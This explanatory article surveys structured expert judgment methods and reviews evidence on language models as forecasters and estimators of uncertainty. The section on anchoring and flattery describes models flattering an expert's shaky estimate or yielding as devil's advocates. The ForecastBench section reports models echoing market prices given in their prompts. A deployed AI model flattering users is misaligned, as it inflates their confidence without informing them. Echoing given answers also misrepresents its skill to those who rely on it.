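# Language models as facilitators, devil's advocates and simulated experts in structured expert judgment

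## What is structured expert judgment, and what could a language model do in it?

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures for getting probabilities and estimates from a panel of experts when there is too little data to calculate them. For example, a health agency may have to decide whether to pay for a cancer treatment whose trials followed patients for only a short time, or a nuclear regulator may need the probability of an accident that has never happened. The procedures specify in advance which experts the organizers ask, what the experts see of each other's answers, and how the answers are combined into one. The step in which an expert gives a probability, estimate or range is called elicitation.

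Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, call a procedure structured only if it uses more than one expert, avoids free round-table discussion, and is limited to questions whose answers someone could check, at least in principle. They also treat structured expert judgment as a fallback for when organizers can't collect better data.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write briefings, summarize dozens of opinions, argue a contrary case or give their own probability estimates. Whether this would harm an expert panel's work depends on what the panel's procedures are meant to protect.

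### What goes wrong in a meeting

Consulting experts by putting them in a room together works badly, and researchers at the RAND Corporation, the Californian institute where the best-known structured procedure began, spent years studying why. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports that the person who talks most has a large influence on the group's opinion, though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves the members' own interests rather than the problem. Members also conform, often against their own better judgment. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, adds that people dislike giving up an opinion once they have voiced it in public. Together, these habits allow a group to settle early on the opinion of the first confident speaker.

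Dalkey had evidence for this from a 1968 study, in which his team asked fourteen groups of students about 350 almanac-type questions and collected about 13,000 answers. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate, while anonymous exchange of answers made it more accurate. Students guessing at almanac facts are very different from engineers judging a reactor, so the result is a reason to be cautious about meetings, but it doesn't show how much harm they do to real panels.

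People can be overconfident even when they make their judgments alone. When asked how probable an event is, they tend to answer an easier question, which is how readily they can recall or imagine one. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, name this substitution as one source of overconfident estimates. Inviting only the most eminent people doesn't help either. According to Hanea and colleagues, credentials and peer recommendations do not correlate with the quality of a person's judgments about uncertain facts.

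### A Delphi study, round by round

RAND developed the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates in rounds and receive a summary of the panel's answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of risk from AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an unusually large Delphi study.

First, a briefing gave every expert a standard definition of each risk and a five-level scale of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Six experts had already tested the scale while thinking aloud, and the researchers had then raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

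In September 2025, each expert privately divided 100 percentage points among the five levels for the next five years. They did this only for risks within their own knowledge, and could give written reasons. In October, they saw histograms of the whole panel's answers and a summary of the written reasons, followed by the reasons themselves with names removed, and could revise their figures. In November, they repeated this with the October results, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. The researchers then averaged the final distributions. The panel's mean probability of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as before.

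Saeri and colleagues describe this number as a summary of expert belief, not as a frequency anyone has checked. They chose panelists for their knowledge of AI risk, and they point out that in long-range forecasting such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people selected for a long record of unusually accurate forecasts.

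The rounds usually bring estimates closer together. In RAND's first Delphi experiment, in the early 1950s, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a given amount. Brown reports that the largest answer was about 100 times the smallest at first and about three times the smallest after five questionnaires.

But a panel can agree and be wrong. Brown also describes a small test from 1964 in which one group answered factual questions four times with feedback, while a control group answered twice with none. The group with feedback reached a closer consensus, but its estimates were no more accurate than the control group's. Dalkey's larger experiments four years later gave more favorable results for feedback. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published, still called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically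 unvalidated. The case for private first estimates looks solid. It is less certain how much the later rounds add, and a narrower spread of estimates is not by itself evidence that they add anything.

### IDEA, SHELF and the cost of doing it properly

Two widely used relatives of Delphi let the experts talk to each other. One, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), puts a discussion between two private estimates. As Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, experts study the problem alone and answer anonymously, see how the group answered, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and then answer anonymously again. The facilitator runs the procedure, asks the questions and guides the discussion, but gives no estimates. The organizers combine the second answers by formula, and the experts don't have to agree.

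The Sheffield framework, SHELF, also begins with individual judgments, but it ends with the group settling on a single probability distribution. If agreement does not come by itself, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would characterize the group's views. Soares and colleagues warn that pressing for consensus can make the final distribution narrower than the experts' real uncertainty. (A further method, Roger Cooke's classical model, does without discussion of the estimates and gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose true answers the organizers know or will soon learn.)

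It is still unclear which of these works best. Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment comparing them, and of no study that measured how much the facilitator influences the group. Without a measurement of that influence, there is no human baseline for testing whether a model facilitates as well as a person.

All of these methods are slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an IDEA-style study with nine cybersecurity experts and an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, had ten uncertain factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range and reasons for each. With two or more rounds, a study like this takes weeks or months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round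 Delphi takes three to four months, with specialists who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The results reflect the experts' judgment at the time, and nobody has the budget to update them. Language models are attractive in practice because they could make this work faster and cheaper, whether or not they know anything the experts do not.

### Scoring a forecast, and why averaging helps

A panelist is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events they give a probability of 0.8, about eight in ten should occur. Calibration also applies to ranges. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the usual format, in which an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles). The truth should fall between the low and high values nine times in ten. If it falls there only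 half the time, the expert is overconfident.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

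The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term comes from the event's own unpredictability and does not depend on q. The term before it is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster who adjusts an estimate to look bold or please the chair should expect a worse score.

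Combining several people's estimates helps for a different reason, which is that their errors can partly cancel. Suppose a bridge will cost 100 million and two engineers estimate 80 million and 130 million. Their errors average 25 million, but the mean of their estimates, 105 million, is off by only 5 million because one estimate was too low and the other too high. If they had estimated 120 million and 130 million, their errors would still average 25 million, but the mean would also be off by 25 million, so averaging would not have helped.

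Dalkey states only a weak general guarantee, that the error of the mean is never larger than the members' average error. The mean does better than that when the members' errors partly cancel. They did in his data, where group error kept falling as groups grew to 29 members. Hanea and colleagues conclude from later studies that five to twelve experts are enough and that further members add very little. The more correlated the members' errors are, the sooner extra members stop helping. That is why these protocols collect the first estimates in private, and why Hanea and colleagues count the dependence that discussion creates as one of its drawbacks.

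### The jobs a model could take

An elicitation involves a decision maker who needs the answer, an analyst who designs the exercise, a facilitator, and the experts. A language model could do part of the work of any of them except the decision maker.

A language model could draft the questions and the briefing, which would plainly give it some influence over the answers. In an early RAND Delphi with 82 respondents, described in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked when drugs that change personality would come into wide use. The median answer was 2050. They suspected that people were reading the question in different ways and reworded it, and the median moved to 2000. After another rewording and another round of reasons, it moved to 1983. The panel's membership also changed a little, and Gordon and Helmer only conjectured about what caused the shifts.

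A model could also facilitate, by summarizing the experts' reasons between rounds or steering a live discussion. Saeri and colleagues have already used language models to help summarize their experts' written comments, and checked the output themselves. Another possible job is devil's advocate, a participant assigned to argue against the view the group is settling on.

Each expert could instead have a model as a private adviser, to look up facts or criticize a draft estimate. In 1968, Brown imagined a similar role for a "resource analyst", who would research the panelists' side questions and pass the answers round with references.

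The most ambitious use of a language model is as a simulated expert on the panel. The model is prompted to answer as an expert with a stated background, called its persona. Lorenz and Fritz use models for every expert and for the mediator, so people only specify the problem.

### Anchoring, flattery and homogenization

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate further than the information in that number justifies. Delphi shows people numbers on purpose, and an expert who moves from 10% to 20% on learning that most colleagues said 30% may simply be learning from them. The move is anchoring if a number with no value as evidence would have shifted the expert as far. The risk is greatest when a model advises individual members or when people see a simulated expert's estimate, but a careless example figure in a briefing can do the same damage. Hanea and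 colleagues report that data from IDEA studies suggest experts hold firmly to their own first judgments and change them only for good reasons, so a model's number would probably do more harm before the private round than after it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user regardless of the merits. The danger is obvious when an expert uses a model as a private adviser. If the model calls a shaky estimate well reasoned, the expert becomes more confident without being better informed, and overconfidence is already a problem among experts. Sycophancy would also make a model useless as a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate that gives way at the first objection may be worse than none, because the group can then believe it has considered the other side. A simulated expert might likewise move toward the panel's median only because it tends to agree, and the results would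 look like those of a successful Delphi.

Homogenization is a loss of variety among judgments, so that panelists make the same errors. This undermines averaging, which works because different errors partly cancel out. TheLLM-simulated panel is the clearest case, since five personas on one model have different instructions but draw on the same training. Human panels can also be affected. If twelve experts each consult the same model in private, their answers are no longer independent, even though they are still anonymous, and nothing in the protocol would reveal this. A facilitating model could have a similar effect by leaving a lone dissenter's argument out of the summary, as could a drafting model by giving everyone the same partial selection of evidence.

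## How accurate are language models at forecasting events?

These dangers matter most if a model's estimates are good enough for people to want them on a panel, and as of late 2026 the estimates often are. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has since found almost no gap between its best human forecasters and its best bots. But both results come largely from questions that resolve within months, and expert panels often face harder questions.

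### How ForecastBench works

Researchers can easily spoil a forecasting test by asking a model about events that are already over, because its training data may contain the outcome or its search tool may find an article from after the supposed forecast date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, count both as leakage, which makes the score less reliable. Early claims that models could forecast as well as people were often based on tests with leakage or small samples. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), for example, a pool of twelve models was about as accurate as a human crowd on 31 questions. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists this paper among those that critics fault for leakage.

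ForecastBench avoids the problem by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025). Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Much of the argument about the results concerns the fact that models on the main leaderboard are given the crowd's forecast along with the question.

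Different forecasters answer different questions, so a plain Brier score would favor whoever got the easy ones. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. On a market question, the difficulty is the market's own squared error. If the forecaster says f, the market says m and the outcome is o, the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)².

Suppose the market gives an event 90%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it does not happen. The forecaster's Brier score is a poor 0.64, but the market's is 0.81, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.17, which is better than the market's adjusted score of zero. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model uses all the answers to estimate the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. The published score adds back an average difficulty to resemble an ordinary Brier score, and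 it weights market and dataset questions equally.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index, defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100% (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*). Someone who always answers 50% gets 50%, and a perfect forecaster gets 100%.

### The parity result of July 2026

In October 2025 the superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the models' progress linearly and expected them to match the superforecasters in November 2026, give or take a year. By March 2026 the best systems scored 67.9% on the Brier Index and the superforecasters 70.6%, and Kučinskas and colleagues moved the expected date to May 2027. Four months later, the institute announced that the models had probably reached parity.

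The leading system in July came from the company Cassi AI. It counted as indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as did entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.41). The figures were 16% and 15% for xAI's entries and 14% for DeepMind's. These p-values can't establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, only that the sample is too small to tell them apart. The xAI and DeepMind figures are also consistent with a modest human lead.

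On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. The institute sees these questions as the better test of human-like judgment because many concern one-off events, while dataset questions favor machines that can look up a lot of data. On a preliminary leaderboard of only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Early rankings there can change quickly. Four DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three of them no longer did by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

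The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it cautions that its statistical extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time. It also notes that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the institute considers the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI surpassing them.

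### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied the same month in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute compares constantly improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. The superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024. The company says they had many questions to answer in little time and did not work in teams. About eight of them answered each question. The company says it normally assigns at least 16, uses red teams (colleagues who attack the forecast), and updates forecasts as news comes in.

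The superforecasters and today's models have no questions in common, so the whole comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. This matters more than the age of the superforecasters' forecasts, because a forecast made in 2024 about the following months does not get worse afterwards. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked one way in which the adjustment could mislead. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a batch with many such questions could make whoever answered it look more skilled than they are. For the superforecasters' batch, the correction was 0.0006, against a lead over the market of 0.0173, which is reassuring about market questions. On dataset questions, the AI teams have a different advantage because they now know the data series in advance and can tune their systems to them.

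The lack of teamwork is harder to dismiss and matters more for expert panels. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. If that is right, a system that matches the median of eight hurried people working alone could still do worse than a well-run panel, and ForecastBench's results don't show whether it would.

The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until it publishes the results, language models will still be compared with human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment has complained that if the new round uses the same design, its forecasts will only go out of date again.

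### Copying the market price

Market questions have a separate weakness, because models can repeat the market forecast in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues themselves noticed in 2025 that several models were doing this. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts, and 26 of 122 were identical. Good Judgment objected in July 2026 that nobody had examined whether the new leading models were doing the same.

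Dominus examined it in August, using the benchmark's public data. The benchmark measures a market question's difficulty by the market's own error, so anyone who submits the market price on the day forecasts are due gets an adjusted score of exactly zero. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On the Brier Index for market questions, copying the older price would score about 70.9%, and copying the fresher one 72.3%. About three quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the older price would have. In a stricter test of 527 entries against the fresher price, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

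Cassi's system, however, scored 76.6%, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the market prices, scored 75.6%. Copying those prices can't by itself explain either score. Tested individually, both beat the market (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters), and Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had singled out both beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for a high score on partly the same questions. The best systems probably add something to the market price, but the evidence is limited, and most entries are less accurate than the price alone.

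A system may also rely on markets without copying them. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market, and the system's written reasons showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut, which happened, while the market stayed in the low 90s. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (November 2026) reported that superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. (Both figures assumed a result in Alaska, where the race was undecided; the other result would have widened the gap.) The company did not score any AI system on those races, and races on a single night tend to swing together, so 16 of them provide less evidence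 than 16 unrelated events. Still, skilled people today, given time and colleagues, seem able to improve on a market price.

### Metaculus's live matches

FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, largely avoids both problems. People and bots answer the same questions in the same months, and the organizers hide the human forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of Metaculus's Pros, its top human forecasters, answered 99 of them. The organizers picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer and combined their forecasts into a team forecast, mostly by taking the median. They combined the Pros' forecasts in the same way.

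The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. The bots would score about −20 if they gave 65% to every true outcome and the Pros gave 80%, and about −1.25 if the bots gave 79% instead. Wilson (2026) sets out the series so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and earlier reports from Metaculus give the intervals.

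| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

Through mid-2025 the bots were clearly behind and not visibly catching up, but almost the whole gap disappeared between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Good Judgment's July reply cited this series as evidence that people still led by a large margin. That argument no longer holds given the spring results, which Metaculus published in September.

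The summer p-value means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. But the margin of error implied by the p-value is about six points in either direction, so the result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good.

The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. The Pros' team also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins, which brought the average difference close to zero.

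Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament in which bots compete with the site's ordinary users. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup, which was still in progress. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such standings to exhibition results and doesn't think they prove that bots and people forecast equally well. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people.

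Adding more bots to the team made it much worse. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the top ten had done in 2024. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but scores fell as teams grew larger, levelling off at about 50 members. The likely reason is that the median of many weak forecasts is itself weak, even if a few members forecast well. An organizer would do better to choose a few forecasters with good records than to add more. Hanea and colleagues likewise found little benefit in expanding human panels beyond a dozen experts. Two small Metaculus tests suggest that running one model under several personalities helps little or not at all, though how much variety among models helps is a larger question.

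### Bare models and forecasting systems

A language model on its own has only its training and the text of the question, but the leaders of these tournaments use more elaborate systems. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

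The institute runs its own simple models on market questions both with and without the market price. Dominus calculates a median Brier Index of 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it, barely above the 50% earned by always answering 50%. Those runs span many rounds and include older models, so they understate what a bare model could do in late 2026. But they suggest that much of a good score can come from the information in the prompt.

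Metaculus's own bots fall in between. They receive a summary of recent news and a single standard prompt with instructions to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about. One such bot, running OpenAI's o1, won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025. But spring 2026 was the first season in which none of them reached the top ten, and only one, running GPT-5.1, made the top twenty. In that season's Metaculus Cup, a similar bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 participants, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions. Preseen's specialized system came third in the same Cup.

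Metaculus estimated from its fall 2025 tournament that a good system built around a model improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Search appears to matter most. In one developer's live test, the Brier score was 3.6 times worse without it. Developers also commonly recalibrate a bot by fitting a curve to its past forecasts and their outcomes, then using the curve to correct new forecasts. On Metaculus questions, this improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. In a survey of bot makers, prize-winning bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others, but the winners may simply have been better builders who also spent more.

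General-purpose models are catching up with specialized forecasting systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts general-purpose models in May 2026 close to the combined forecast of all Metaculus users but far from the Pros. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that they were about six months behind the specialized systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. Metaculus had extrapolated that its single-prompt bots would do so around June 2027. Whichever date is right, an organizer who types a panel's question into a model without search probably won't get the accuracy seen at the top of the leaderboards.

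### Conditional questions, causes and AI progress

The questions in these tournaments also tend to be easier to settle than a panel's. By Dominus's count, half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, meaning the crowd already considers them nearly decided. Good Judgment adds that most of the questions resolved so far are short-range, and that ForecastBench has tested only yes-or-no answers. In expert elicitation, experts are commonly asked for ranges for uncertain quantities, which need different tests.

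Panels often ask for conditional probabilities. Saeri and colleagues, for example, asked how likely catastrophe was if governments and companies carried on as before. About a year before Alexander's essay, the institute tested models on such questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand what a conditional was. Alexander heard this from researchers at the institute and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The same researchers expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters, and they would not guess whether the models were better or worse than an average smart person. They are working on a fuller test.

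A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a decision maker. Suppose a recession makes an opposition victory more likely and then continues after the election. The economy will look worse after opposition victories even if the victories do it no harm. Someone deciding on a policy wants to know what the policy would cause, and nobody can score a forecast of that in the usual way, because only one of the two possible histories happens. One possible remedy is to forecast the outcome under many combinations of background conditions and compare the forecasts that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which would be too much work for a human panel but fairly inexpensive with a model. At least one company tries something like this, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works. The institute's researchers are studying how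 models handle causal questions using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what happens.

According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. That miss alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, and some experts doubt that AI questions pose a special problem. But repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain by chance. If a panel on AI risk adds a model to correct its members' underestimates, the model may well underestimate progress too.

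## How well do language models state their uncertainty about quantities?

Nearly all of that forecasting record concerns events that either happen or don't. Expert panels often estimate quantities, such as how far the sea will rise or how many people a contaminated food will make ill, and organizers usually ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This is a different skill, because a panelist needs to know both roughly where the answer lies and how wrong that guess could be. Language models are much worse at judging how wrong they could be. Their best guesses are often useful, but in the main tests their ranges have usually been too narrow, sometimes by a very large margin. Most of these tests used models released in 2025 or earlier, so models from late 2026 may do better.

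### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, uses seed questions to test whether a panelist's ranges can be trusted. Hanea and Nane want the seed questions to come from the panel's own subject and to have answers the panelists can't already know. For example, the organizers of a childhood vaccination panel that meets in November could ask about figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December.

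Three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. The truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th another 45%, and above the 95th the remaining 5%. With 20 seed questions, the truths should therefore fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in the four intervals. Suppose a panelist's ranges are too narrow, and the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5. The classical model measures the mismatch as

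2 × Σ observed × ln(observed ÷ expected),

which in this case is 2 × [5 ln(5/1) + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln(5/1)] ≈ 20.4.

If a panelist's percentiles are right, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated panelist would do at least this badly by chance. For the narrow panelist it is about 0.0001. Counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 give a statistic of zero and a score of 1. A perfect score requires at least 20 seed questions, and with ten the best possible score is 0.83. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into the difference between two decent scores, and they treat any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good.

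The calibration score barely penalizes wide ranges. A panelist whose ranges are so wide that they always contain the true value might get counts of 0, 10, 10 and 0, which score about 0.24, a comfortable pass. The classical model therefore also uses an information score, which measures how far a panelist's distribution departs from an even spread over the plausible range. If f is the probability in each of the four intervals (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and r is the share of the plausible range that the interval covers, the score is Σ f ln(f/r), averaged over the questions. On a question about a percentage, the answer 30, 50, 70 scores 0.55 and the answer 40, 50, 60 scores about 1.1, so halving the width roughly doubles the score.

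A panelist's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and panelists below a cut-off on calibration get no weight. Calibration affects the weight much more than information does. If the perfectly calibrated panelist has an information score of 0.55 and the panelist with narrow intervals has 1.14, the second gets about 0.03% of the weight even without a cut-off.

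The organizers then take a weighted average of the panelists' probability distributions. They should not average the percentiles instead. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls this a common and rather severe mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging several language models' percentiles in a spreadsheet is the same mistake. In one food-safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

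### Human experts and their seed questions

Most human experts fail this test. Cooke and his co-authors examined 49 studies carried out after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions from the experts' own fields, and found that about three quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. The experts also differed by more than chance could explain, since randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel rarely reproduced the spread of scores in the real panels. In 42 of the 49 studies, performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights on seed questions that were not used to set the weights.

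Combining the experts' distributions helps a great deal. In 74 studies that Hanea and Nane analyzed, only 6.7% of the combined distributions scored below 0.05, although the seed questions used for scoring had often also been used to set the weights. Averaging narrow distributions centered on different values produces a wide one. Combining would help less if a panel of models were all confident about nearly the same value.

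Critics of the test object that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the organizers choose. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes that the p-value also assumes the seed questions are independent. If several of them concern the same indicator in neighboring regions, one unexpected event can push all the answers out of range together and make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the example above were equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the narrow panelist's statistic would fall to about 12.3 and the score would rise nearly fiftyfold to about 0.007, which is still a fail.

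This matters for testing models because researchers can easily ask a model hundreds of seed questions. If the model's errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, Calleo's formula implies that the questions, however many there are, are worth no more than about 15 independent ones. The questions also have to be new to the model, and its training data may well include published statistics that human experts have never seen.

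### No classical test of models yet

No published study appears to have tested language models' percentile ranges with Cooke's calibration test. Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated experts with a human sea-level panel that had used Cooke's protocol, but this comparison measured agreement with the panel's estimates rather than calibration against known answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) is the nearest attempt. They borrowed the idea of seed questions but used multiple-choice exam questions, and each model gave a probability for every option. A model's weight depended on the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer on the seed questions. With their default setting, a model that typically gives the right answer a probability of 80% gets twice the weight of one that typically gives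 it 40%.

On the harder of the two exams, a panel of seven models of mixed quality answered 83.8% of questions correctly with equal weights and 87.8% with these "Cooke-style" weights. The best single model scored 88.0%, so the weighting recovered most of the accuracy lost to the weaker models. The weights made less difference with a panel of three strong models. This is decent evidence that seed questions can identify unreliable models, but it provides no evidence about ranges, because none of the models gave one.

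### What a model's prior is worth

Other researchers have tested models on quantities without using Cooke's scores. They usually ask for a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the data. In an early study, *Had enough of experts?* (2024), Selby, Iwashita and colleagues prompted models to answer as experts, sometimes with wording from the SHELF protocol. They measured a prior by how many real observations an analyst would need to match it. For example, they asked about December weather in 25 cities and compared the answers with simple statistical models fitted to weather records.

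In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas built a larger test around the same idea. To avoid questions that a model could answer from memory, they took three large datasets (on US health, salaries and company finance) and filtered them by randomly chosen conditions. In a typical question, the model has to estimate the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. That number is unlikely to have been published, but someone who knows the subject could estimate it reasonably well. The test has 178 such statistics, and they gave it to six models, none newer than April 2025.

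Overall, they found that a model's prior is worth about five data samples, such as five patients or five job advertisements, though the figure varies a lot by subject. The table shows how often the central estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the six models, was closer to the truth than an estimate from a small random sample.

| Dataset | Closer than 5 samples | Closer than 30 samples |
|---|---|---|
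| Salaries | 37.0% | 8.7% |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% |

In company finance, o4-mini did as well against a sample of 30 as against a sample of five, probably because a few enormous companies make even a sample of 30 unreliable. The result may therefore reflect how unreliable the samples are more than what the model knows.

Renda and colleagues also scored the whole distributions, using what is in effect a Brier score for the question "is the true value below x?", added up over every possible x. By this measure, o4-mini's prior was about level with five samples in company finance, 17% worse in health and 2.4 times as bad in salaries, so equating the prior with five samples is rather generous. Still, combining five real samples with the prior beat using the samples alone about 70% of the time in all three datasets.

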